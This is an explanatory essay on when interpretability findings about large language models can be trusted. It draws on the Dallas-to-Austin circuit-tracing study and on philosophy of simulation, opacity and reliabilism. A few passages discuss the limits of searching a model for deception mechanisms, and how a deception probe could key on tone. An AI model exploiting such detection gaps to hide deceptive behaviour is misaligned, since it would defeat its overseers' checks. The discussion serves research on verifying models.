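# Trusting interpretability findings about models too large for anyone to check in full

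## What an interpretability finding says and how it is produced

Interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. An *interpretability finding* is a claim about what such a network represents or computes. For example, a finding might be that a language model, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, first identifies the state as Texas. The largest networks perform far too many operations for any person to follow, and the software used to study them is often just as hard to check, so people rely on findings about these networks that nobody has checked from beginning to end.

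Users of computer simulations have been in a similar position since meteorologists and nuclear physicists adopted them after the Second World War. Philosophers of science have argued at length about when to believe a simulation's result if no one can follow the calculation behind it. Much of their vocabulary applies to interpretability, but how well it fits a finding depends on what researchers are claiming and how they arrived at it.

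### Networks, features and replacement models

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. The *weights* are the numbers that govern this arithmetic. Training adjusts them slightly, over and over, to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. A *language model* is a network that takes in text, cut into words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. The numbers a network produces internally while processing an input are its *activations*. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next.

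Nobody chooses a model's weights by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone who wants to know what it has learned must work that out from the weights. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines *mechanistic interpretability* as studying a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand.

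Each neuron contributes one entry to the list of activations, but interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers look instead for *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (a fixed pattern across many neurons) that they take to stand for something, such as "Texas". A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say produces one behaviour.

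A common tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. It is a second network, trained to reproduce the activations it receives by combining entries from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty for using many entries at once. The entries often match recognisable topics. But Šekrst and Geld stress that the training rewards only accuracy and sparsity, so an unreadable dictionary could score just as well. Someone names the entries later by looking at what each one responds to.

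A similar tool, the *transcoder*, takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, again using a few active features. Researchers can replace parts of the network with transcoders and study the resulting *replacement model*. This more readable network is trained to imitate the *target model*, which is the network the finding is about.

### The Dallas finding

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a method built on replacement models, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released the previous October. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence during training, or it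 might go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Both routes give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

Lindsey and colleagues found that features they had labelled "Texas" became active and, together with features for "capital", promoted the answer "Austin". They then ran *interventions*, changing internal values of Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and observing the effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed largely the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

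In one test, the researchers took the features for California from a parallel prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. They concluded that the model reasons in two steps and takes a shortcut at the same time.

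### What each step takes on trust

Researchers go through several stages of processing to get from the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku to a sentence about two-step reasoning, and a reader takes something different on trust at each stage.

Recording the activations is the safest step. Software can copy them exactly from the computer's memory, so the reader only has to trust that the code picked the right layers and positions. Outsiders cannot repeat the recording for this model, though, because Anthropic does not publish its weights.

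Claude 3.5 Haiku alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each position. The replacement model, with 30 million features, imitates only the perceptrons. Its training minimises the squared reconstruction error, $\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2$, plus a penalty on active features, where $y^\ell$ is the output of the perceptron in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the imitation. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for the largest version. For a particular prompt, they add error terms that supply whatever the features missed, and they copy the attention patterns from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as Claude 3.5 Haiku on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is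 no evidence that the two networks reach the output in the same way.

The researchers compute an *attribution graph* from the corrected model, a diagram of which features contributed to which. Each arrow's strength is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the next one, or $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$. The strengths of the arrows that arrive at a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes those that matter little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The reader has to trust that the interesting part of the computation does not lie in what the researchers discarded, in the error terms, or in the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given. Sometimes it does, as when Ameisen and colleagues asked the model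 in which year the Second World War ended, with three options to choose from. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not explain how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because the model did this through attention.

A researcher then labels each feature by reading passages of text on which it is active, and groups features with related labels by hand. The "Texas" feature in the Dallas finding is one of these groups, and one feature in it responds specifically to text about Texas law and government. Labels can be wrong without anyone noticing. Ameisen and colleagues could check theirs thoroughly in one domain, the addition of numbers below 100, because there are only 10,000 such problems and they could plot each feature's activity on all of them. They found many mistakes in labels they had written from text examples alone. One feature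 they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to a pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9. Researchers can't check the "Texas" label this way because nobody has a complete list of Texas-related inputs.

Published findings are selected and simplified, and other people's retellings leave out more. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from these successes, and they acknowledge that simplifying the published diagrams involved subjective judgement. In their short summary, Šekrst and Geld describe a single Texas feature and leave out the shortcut. Anthropic's public announcement compares the method to a microscope, which is a little generous because the method examines a second model built to stand in for the original.

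The finding would be fairly weak if it rested on this chain alone. The swap experiment strengthens it because "Sacramento" came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, not from the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects. If the "Texas" label had been badly mistaken, there would have been little reason to expect the swap to produce the capital of California. Šekrst and Geld also treat the graph as a hypothesis that the intervention turns into a finding. They add that the intervention reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it, because the features that the researchers manipulated still belong to the transcoder.

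### Four kinds of claim

Researchers often state findings of very different strength in similar words. It helps to separate four claims: that a network encodes X, that it uses X, that it computes Y by step A and then step B, and that it contains no Z. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, match claims of this sort to evidence with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels:

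- Association: do A and B go together?
- Intervention: does changing A change B?
- Counterfactual: in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been?

Evidence from one level does not license a claim at a higher one.

The claim that **a network encodes X** means, in its weakest sense, that someone can read X off the network's activations, and an association between the two is enough to show it. The standard tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict X from recorded activations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older language model. A probe could identify a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that similar probes could also learn random labels. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes use. BERT still predicted words about as well as before,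 so it seems hardly to have needed that information.

The word "encodes" has no settled meaning. Joshi and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual claim in the codebook for their literature survey, but as a weaker claim of association in the checklist they offer researchers. How such words are read affects the survey's main result. They compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, or 47% under a more lenient coding. Language models annotated the claims, and in a repeat with a fixed prompt the share ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Joshi and colleagues warn that the figure measures wording, not the reliability of the results. Loose wording is evidently common, but the exact percentage does not mean much, and readers can judge a claim better by its experiment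 than by its verb.

**A network uses X.** This claim means that X affects what the network does, so supporting it requires an intervention. The California swap is one such intervention, and it shows that changing the "Texas" group on this prompt changes the answer in the expected way. It does not show that the answer depends on Texas alone (the shortcut suggests otherwise), or that the same would happen on untested prompts.

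**A network computes Y by step A and then step B.** This claim adds an order and an intermediate result. Changing the early step should change the later one and leave unchanged whatever does not depend on the early step. Lindsey and colleagues saw roughly this when they suppressed "Dallas". Often the claim also includes a counterfactual about one particular run, such as that the model would not have answered "Austin" if the "Texas" features had been inactive. Pearl's procedure for evaluating a counterfactual is to infer the background conditions of the actual case, change one thing, and work out what follows with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary interventions on activations make the change but omit the rest of the procedure.

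A researcher can rerun the same prompt through the same neural network with one value altered, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when such a rerun amounts to a true counterfactual. Even if it often does, the researcher still has to decide what else to hold fixed, such as the attention patterns. A different set of components might also have passed the same tests, so the evidence can show that a mechanism is sufficient for the behaviour without showing that it is the only one.

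**A network contains no Z.** Someone worried about safety might want to know that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users. No single experiment at any of Pearl's levels establishes this, because the claim covers every part of the network and every input. What supports it is a search with a method that would have found Z if Z were there. Suppose that someone puts the chance of Z at 10%, and that the method detects Z one time in four when it is present and never raises a false alarm. After a search that turns up nothing, the chance is still

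$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 7.7\%.$$

The numbers are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method. They write that if it found no problem, that would be only very modest evidence against the model being dangerous, since the method could well have missed one.

### Simulation, verification and validation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. In a climate model, for example, the equations describe the air at every point, but a computer can only handle a finite number of points, so programmers divide the atmosphere into cells. Roy and Oberkampf, in *Simulation Verification and Validation*, mention cells 15 kilometres wide and one kilometre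 high. The program then calculates approximate values for each cell, one time step after another.

Roy and Oberkampf break the difference between a simulated value and the true value in nature into four parts:

$$E_{\text{sim}} = E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4$$

$E_1$ is the error from approximation, such as using cells of finite size. $E_2$ comes from faulty algorithms and programming mistakes. $E_3$ is the error in the equations, measured against experiment, and $E_4$ is the error in the experimental measurement. Because the parts add up, two errors of opposite sign can cancel, and a simulation can agree with the data despite both errors.

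*Verification* checks that a computation correctly does what its designers specified, and it deals with $E_1$ and $E_2$. *Validation* checks that a model or explanation fits its target well enough for the intended use, and it deals with $E_3$. A model can pass validation for one use and fail it for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Winsberg objects that the two checks are hard to separate in practice. Modellers often choose equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes to offset errors in the calculation, so good results are evidence for the equations and the calculation together, not for either one alone.

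Interpretability has rough counterparts for each element:

| | Computer simulation | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Equations, for example of air flow | The tool's objective: rebuild activations from few active features |
| Implementation | The code that solves the equations approximately | The software that trains the replacement model and computes the graph |
| Target | A physical system, such as the atmosphere | The target model, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku |
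| Verification | Does the code solve the equations? | Does the software meet the objective and compute the graph correctly? |
| Validation | Do the equations fit the atmosphere well enough for the purpose? | Does the explanation fit what the target model computes, well enough for the purpose? |

The first row is the weakest match because a climate model's equations already describe air, whereas a transcoder's objective doesn't refer to Texas, state capitals or two-step reasoning. Those ideas enter only with the graph and its labels, after the software has finished. Perfectly verifying the tool therefore leaves more to validate than perfectly verifying a climate code.

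Interpretability researchers have a great advantage in validation over scientists who use simulations. According to Winsberg, scientists tend to use simulations where data are sparse and experiments are impractical or unethical. Climate scientists, for example, cannot rerun the twentieth century with a different ocean. A neural network can be measured at every internal point, so the measurement error term in Roy and Oberkampf's sum is nearly zero for activations. Anyone with access to the weights can also rerun the network on the same input, change one value, and restore it.

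Interpretability lacks an accepted theory to start from. Climate modellers begin with established physics, and part of the reason to believe their results is that this physics has held up elsewhere. Interpretability researchers know every arithmetic operation in a network, but they have no agreed theory of which larger units the operations form, or of whether features are the right ones. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy, and Barez and colleagues say the field's standards are still evolving.

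Some social science simulations are in the same situation. They model many individuals who follow simple rules, often with no established theory behind the rules. Some social scientists consider a social pattern explained once a simulation produces a similar one. This standard is weak because quite different rules might produce the same pattern. A plausible attribution graph is open to the same objection, although researchers can test the graph by intervening on the network.

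## Why no one can check a large model step by step

The most direct test of the Dallas finding would be to follow the whole calculation from the prompt to "Austin" and see what each step contributes. Anyone who could do that would not need a replacement model or a labelled graph. Philosophers call a process *epistemically opaque* to people who can't follow it this way. They disagree about where the opacity comes from, and therefore about whether interpretability could remove it.

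### Humphreys's definitions

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, brought the term into the debate about simulation. As Beisbart recounts in *Opacity thought through* (2021), Humphreys wrote in 2004 that many simulations are opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most of the steps between their initial and final states. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, then gave two general definitions:

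- A process is **epistemically opaque** to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements.
- A process is **essentially epistemically opaque** to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

If $R$ is the set of relevant elements and $K$ is the set of elements the person knows at the time, the process is opaque whenever $R \not\subseteq K$. Ordinary opacity can therefore end either because the person learns more, so that $K$ grows, or because $R$ turns out to be smaller than it looked.

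Under the definition, one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque, so the process is as opaque to someone who knows nearly everything about it as to someone who knows nothing. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* for treating opacity as a matter of degree.

Humphreys says only that what counts as "relevant" varies with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Philosophers have long argued over whether users of scientific instruments must know what happens between input and output at all. But Humphreys holds that most simulations involve computations so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them.

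### Access and surveyability

Humphreys also doesn't say what it takes to know an element. Durán and Formanek (2018) address this in *Grounds for trust* by treating the process as a justification, much like an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, so the relevant elements are the steps. A person may not know the steps because they lack *access* to them, for instance when the computer discards intermediate values. Even with access, a person may be unable to *survey* the steps, that is, to check every one of them in the time available.

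A program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to someone who understands the computer's circuits and writes the program in machine code, because that person can justify everything it does. Most useful programs are far too long for anyone to do this.

On Durán and Formanek's account, transparency must require both access to all the steps of a process and the ability to survey them, because they say that people with full access would usually still be unable to check everything. The wording of their definition is slightly off, since it calls a process opaque to a person who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps. Read literally, this means that access alone would end the opacity.

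Language models with published weights show why the difference matters. Anyone can download such a model and look up any number in it. At one parameter per second, without sleep, reading a model with 70 billion parameters would take

$$\frac{7 \times 10^{10}\ \text{seconds}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 2{,}200\ \text{years}.$$

After reading the parameters, a person would still have to check the calculations. To produce one fragment of text, a standard model of this size multiplies by nearly every parameter once and adds up the results, which takes about 140 billion operations. At one operation per second, checking them would take about 4,400 years for one fragment and over two million years for an answer of 500 fragments.

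About 9,700 people working full time could read all the parameters in a year, but each would have seen only roughly seven million numbers, and none would know what the whole model does. A similar division of labour did work during the French Revolution, when large groups of human computers produced mathematical tables. Charles Babbage described their work in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Each needed to understand only a small step. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schliesser, points out that the mathematician in charge could still, in principle, check every step. That mathematician had a plan that set out the purpose of each step, but nobody has such a plan for the weights of a language model.

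### What "impossible" means

Whether a language model is *essentially* opaque depends on what "impossible" means in the second definition. Durán and Formanek consider several readings. On a logical reading, the model would not be essentially opaque, because a person checking 70 billion numbers involves no contradiction. A metaphysical reading requires an account of human nature, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. A physical reading requires a choice of physical theory, since Newton's physics and Einstein's allow different things. Even then, it is hard to see which law of physics would forbid a 2,200-year audit, though no person lives long enough to finish one.

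Durán and Formanek focus on what people can do with finite time, space and mental capacity. This agrees with Humphreys's view that arguments about what is possible "in principle" are often beside the point. He calls it a "philosophical fantasy" to reason about a future computer that could calculate everything in no time.

The practical reading is the useful one for interpretability, but it makes essential opacity depend on a model's size, with no sharp cutoff. At one parameter per second, a person could read a million-parameter network in less than twelve days. A model with 70 billion parameters would take far longer than an 80-year life, which has about 2.5 billion seconds.

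Whether a model can be checked step by step also depends on which aids are allowed. The same question came up over the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand configurations. According to Beisbart, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable for this reason, and Paul Teller replied that the mathematicians had surveyed the configurations with a computer's help. On Teller's view, a researcher who scans every weight with software has surveyed the model too. Tymoczko's stricter usage seems better here because it marks the point where people start to rely on a machine they have not checked.

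Durán and Formanek argue that people can reasonably believe a result without examining the steps behind it. Under their proposal, *computational reliabilism*, evidence that a process is reliable can justify belief in its results. If they are right, essential opacity need not be alarming.

### Where the opacity comes from

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that large programs don't have to be opaque. He agrees that nobody can check every path through a large program, but he thinks nobody needs to if the program consists of well-separated modules. In his view, simulations become opaque because their builders take shortcuts. In a study he cites of a large, long-lived software system, defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects within one component, and were six to eight times more likely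 to survive into the next release.

Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates its own opacity. Modules hide details, so a programmer who uses one doesn't see how it works. This reply is only partly convincing, because hidden details do no harm if someone else has checked the module, and a programmer with a reason to look inside usually can.

A bigger problem for Newman's argument is that it doesn't apply to a language model's weights, because nothing guarantees that training will produce separate parts with clear boundaries. It applies well to the software that trains and runs the model, which people write and can divide into modules. Better engineering would make that software easier to check, but not the weights.

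In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke draw a related contrast between two sources of opacity. Simulations are opaque because they are complex. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, simulate a collision by linking models of the collision itself, the particles it produces, and the detector that records them. Experts understand the individual models, but the combination is hard to follow. Deep learning is opaque because of its method, which automatically adjusts the network's weights to the data. Boge and Grünke regard both kinds of opacity as contingent, meaning researchers can overcome them to some extent, and treat what a network has really learned as a further question.

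In 2014, the computer scientist Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained networks to recognise signs of new particles in simulated collision data. A network with five hidden layers did almost as well with basic measurements alone as when it also received quantities that physicists had derived from them, such as the masses of short-lived particles. Networks with one hidden layer did clearly worse without the derived quantities. The deeper network had apparently learned something equivalent to these quantities, but its success did not show what it had learned.

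A person could therefore understand the training algorithm completely and still not know what a network had learned. The same is true of a language model. Baldi and colleagues already knew which quantities were useful because they used simulated data, but nobody has a list of everything a language model could have learned from its training text.

In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects that accounts of opacity usually attribute it to a person's lack of skill, bad practice or the limits of human nature. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources and would remain even if the person overcame those limits. If his argument holds for language models, a reader with unlimited time and memory would still find them partly opaque.

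It is not obvious what that could be. Suppose a model's answers about state capitals depended on tiny contributions from everywhere in the network, with no simpler pattern behind them. A tireless reader would know every contribution and still have no short explanation. But under Humphreys's definition, nothing would be opaque to this reader, who knows all the elements. The example supports Alvarado only if opacity includes a failure to understand. Either way, it shows that interpretability researchers can't assume that a short explanation exists.

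### Checking every step without understanding

Beisbart argues that opacity includes a failure to understand. He imagines a super-scientist called Susan who has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable is greater than 1 at one step and was greater than 0.8 at the step before, but she may not realise that the earlier fact is part of the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to tell what would have happened if one of the values had been different.

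Someone who checked every operation behind a model's answer "Austin" would know that the computer had multiplied and added correctly, but might not know whether the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. This seriously limits what we can learn by checking a language model step by step. Correct steps in a climate simulation at least show that the result follows from equations that scientists chose for a reason, whereas correct steps in a language model show only that these weights and this prompt lead to this output.

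Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is hard for people to know and understand why it produces its outcomes. On this account, understanding includes being able to work out how an outcome would change if the conditions were slightly different.

His example is a British climate model, HadCM3, which predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Someone could try to explain this number through the physics of the computer, through the computations, or through the modelled ocean and atmosphere. Humans can grasp only the last of these explanations. Scientists can know it because they chose the starting conditions and the equations, and because verification gives them evidence that the program solves the equations well enough. Even so, they could hardly say, without running the model again, how the number would change if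 the model treated clouds differently.

Language models are harder to check because nobody wrote an explanation of them that a person could follow. Interpretability researchers try to construct one afterwards from features and circuits. By Beisbart's standard, the experiment that swapped Texas for California made the model a little less opaque, since it showed how one internal change alters the answer. But it did so for only one kind of prompt, and the model remains opaque in nearly every other respect.

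Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes a finer distinction between three things a person might know about a program:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the program carries out.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data.

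A person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Creel mentions two cosmology software packages whose integration errors went unnoticed until scientists compared their results. The scientists knew what the packages were supposed to calculate, but not how the code did it. Her example for run transparency is telescopes on high-altitude balloons. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware, so the data can be wrong even when the algorithm and the code are both correct.

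Creel says that someone with access to the weights and the input could trace the response of every neuron, at least in a smaller network, without learning why the network classified an image correctly. The person would know the learning algorithm but not the algorithm that the network had learned. A company that publishes a language model's weights and the code that runs it makes a good deal of run transparency possible, but interpretability researchers are seeking functional transparency.

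Creel also warns that one transparent path through a program doesn't make the whole program transparent, because that path may happen to be the simplest. This applies to attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt. Even a perfect graph of the Dallas prompt would give researchers little information about how the model handles medical questions.

### Finding the few elements that matter

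Interpretability researchers could make a bolder claim. Opacity depends only on the relevant elements, so perhaps nobody needs to survey 70 billion parameters. The argument runs as follows:

1. A process is opaque to a person only if the person does not know some relevant element.
2. For a narrow question, such as why this prompt led to "Austin", only a few elements are relevant.
3. An interpretability finding identifies those elements.
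4. Someone who knows the finding therefore faces no opacity about that question.

The argument is valid, and its first premise comes straight from Humphreys's definition. It also fits ordinary practice. A mechanic can explain why a car won't start without listing every part that works.

Beisbart raises two difficulties about relevance that bear on the second premise. The first depends on how a simulation is divided into elements. If the elements are large chunks, such as the state of the whole system at a given time, they are clearly relevant, but a scientist can know them fairly easily, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The second difficulty is that if relevance depends on a person's interests, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care about it. Tying relevance to a stated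 question avoids this, since the same elements are relevant to why the model answered "Austin" whoever asks. On the first difficulty, interpretability researchers are betting that there are useful units larger than a multiplication and smaller than a layer, and features are their main candidate.

The third premise is harder to defend. Researchers who say they have identified *the* relevant elements are also claiming that nothing else in the model matters to the question, but no one has surveyed all the parts they left out.

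Researchers can test a proposed circuit by removing or changing components outside it, but they can't test every combination. Suppose a model has only 1,000 components outside the circuit. Removing them one at a time takes 1,000 experiments, but this can miss components that back each other up, where removing either one has no effect but removing both does. Testing every combination would take $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, experiments, which is more than any person or computer could run.

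Researchers can sometimes know a total without examining each part. The contributions of the arrows in an attribution graph add up, so software can calculate exactly how much the discarded arrows contribute together. A small total is good evidence that the graph has lost little, but it isn't conclusive. Large contributions of opposite sign can cancel, and the total describes the corrected replacement model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku.

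A good finding could therefore make a model transparent for one question, if it has captured everything relevant. Nobody can establish that by inspection, but the finding gives researchers a much smaller claim to test. They can't feasibly read 70 billion numbers, but they can try to show that a dozen groups of features account for an answer.

### The tool is opaque too

To find the relevant features, researchers use a second large network, the replacement model, which, like the target model, is too large to check step by step. A person who spent one minute on each of its 30 million features would need 57 years without a break, and a minute is not long enough to learn what a feature responds to. Nobody has followed the training that produced these features either.

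Interpretability researchers use one opaque network to study another. An odd result may come from either network, and a result that looks reasonable may be no more trustworthy. For example, an apparently neat division into concepts could come from the model being studied or from the penalty that forces the network studying it to use few features at a time.

Newman's advice helps with the code for training the tool and drawing the graph, which researchers can write in clean modules and test one at a time. It doesn't help with the tool's learned weights, for the same reason that it doesn't help with the target model's. Inspecting the tool with another trained network would add another network that nobody has surveyed, and some newer tools are themselves language models.

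People can avoid this regress because they don't have to understand a tool's internals before trusting it. They can compare its output with what the target model does. The California swap was a test of this kind, and the researchers could run it without knowing how training had produced the features they used.

### Relying on people

In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) applies the idea to organisations that use language models. He describes opacity as a situation in which a responsible person cannot survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a desirable output. At present, he says, neither users nor engineers can survey a language model's steps in real time, and it is not obvious that they could always do so afterwards.

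Kenny Easwaran commented on the post that much of this opacity is the same kind that comes with relying on human experts. A patient can't follow everything that leads a doctor to a diagnosis, and the doctor may not be able to either. Schliesser agreed and said this was part of his argument. He thinks language models make an old problem of government worse instead of creating a new one. Rulers have long depended on officials whose work they couldn't follow, and they developed audits, records and courts to cope with this.

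The comparison is a good answer to anyone who insists on following every step before believing a result, because people could believe very little by that standard. But it doesn't show that language models deserve the trust that experts get. One of the other commenters pointed out that people are far less familiar with AI than with other people, and that many users expect to do without anything like peer review. Another argued that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy reached a decision, but no auditor can map how a language model produced its output.

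The last objection is a little too strong. Interpretability researchers have mapped parts of such processes, and Schliesser himself doesn't rule out that future methods will make the internal steps easier to audit. A network is in one way easier to investigate than an official, because engineers can run it again, while an official may forget or lie.

Schliesser also worries about learning from accidents. Aeroplanes carry flight recorders so that investigators can trace a crash to its cause, and he says language models have no equivalent. Engineers with access to the model could in fact record every activation during a run, which would be a more complete record than any flight recorder makes. But crash investigators know what each part of an aeroplane is for and how it normally behaves, while people who study a language model's activations still have to find that out.

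## What can justify belief without a full check

Nobody can check every step that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer "Austin", or every step of the software that traced the answer to "Texas", so anyone who believes the Dallas finding must have some other reason to. Philosophers of simulation disagree about what reason would be good enough.

### Computational reliabilism

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. This view, *process reliabilism*, doesn't require people to know how the process works. Someone who knows nothing about optics or the brain can still be justified in believing there is a chair in the room, because eyesight in good light is usually right.

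Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, but this doesn't follow if a bad machine makes a good cup by luck. For the same reason, one impressive interpretability result is weak evidence that a method is reliable, especially if researchers picked it from many attempts.

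They look for evidence of reliability outside the simulation and name four sources:

- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which looks for agreement among differently built models, as when two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy put its peak at nearly the same time
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge, both of the subject and of the programming

They have no measure of how much each source contributes, but they call expert knowledge weak because it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation strong because these rest on mathematics. They also accept that expert knowledge matters more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. Researchers therefore have to rely more on the weaker source where checking is hardest, and interpretability is in a similar position. The California swap is a form of validation for the "Texas"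 label, but most labels depend on the judgement of whoever read the examples.

Another difficulty, which epistemologists call the generality problem, is how to describe the process whose reliability is in question. "Drawing attribution graphs", "drawing attribution graphs for short factual prompts" and "drawing attribution graphs to look for deception" could all describe the same work, but the success rate could differ greatly depending on which description is used. It seems sensible to describe the process as narrowly as the claim, so that successes on prompts about state capitals don't count towards findings about deception. But narrow descriptions leave few past cases for judging reliability.

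### Where the chain ends

Evidence of reliability can itself be unreliable. Durán and Formanek mention a well-known simulation of segregation, which starts from a random arrangement of residents. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, even if the rest of the program is sound.

On Goldman's view, a belief is justified if the process that generated it is reliable, even if nobody knows that it is. Durán and Formanek find this unsatisfactory because it can't explain why scientists verify anything. They allow a researcher to believe a result without further proof if a reliable simulation produced it. But a researcher who claims that a verification procedure is reliable must give reasons, and those reasons will depend on other methods, which must be reliable too. Durán and Formanek call this a "retrospective reliability chain" and admit in a footnote that they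 can't say where it ends.

Every theory of justification faces some version of this problem, but it still matters where a particular chain of reasons stops. Suppose a researcher trusts a feature's label because a language model wrote it, trusts the language model because its labels agree with people's, and trusts the people because they are experts. Nobody in this chain already knew what any feature stood for. Belief in the swap experiment has a firmer stopping point, because the target model produced the word "Sacramento" and anyone present could read it.

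The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with a person who has the evidence. For example, a physicist can believe a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only if someone has checked the proof. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) applies this argument to deep learning.

### Reliability indicators

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account from simulations to algorithms in general, including machine learning. He replaces the four sources with an open-ended set of *reliability indicators*, which he sorts into three types:

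- the algorithm's technical performance, such as its accuracy and how it handles errors
- its place in scientific practice, such as whether it uses established theories and expert knowledge
- its social assessment, through debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities

He also treats reliability as a propensity, so it depends on how an algorithm would usually perform over an appropriate range of cases. The algorithm's past record is only evidence of this.

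Durán's cautionary example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means that it would rank a random photo from the criminal group above one from the other group about 95% of the time. Durán misreads this as classifying about 95% of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still thinks that nobody would be justified in believing its outputs, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing connected the network to any knowledge of these.

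An interpretability tool could fail in the same way. A probe might separate honest from deceptive statements almost perfectly in a dataset that researchers wrote, but do so by detecting some other difference between them, such as tone.

Durán contrasts Wu and Zhang's network with BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for Covid-19. Its developers had built in existing knowledge of genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the team that proposed it largely accepted the concern. Interpretability findings have less of this support, because the field has little established theory to build in, and outsiders can debate a finding about a commercial model but often can't repeat the experiment.

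Durán acknowledges that he cannot fully say how people should weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. For example, if a tool reconstructs activations very accurately but two teams label its features differently, his account gives no rule for deciding which matters more.

### Trust by default

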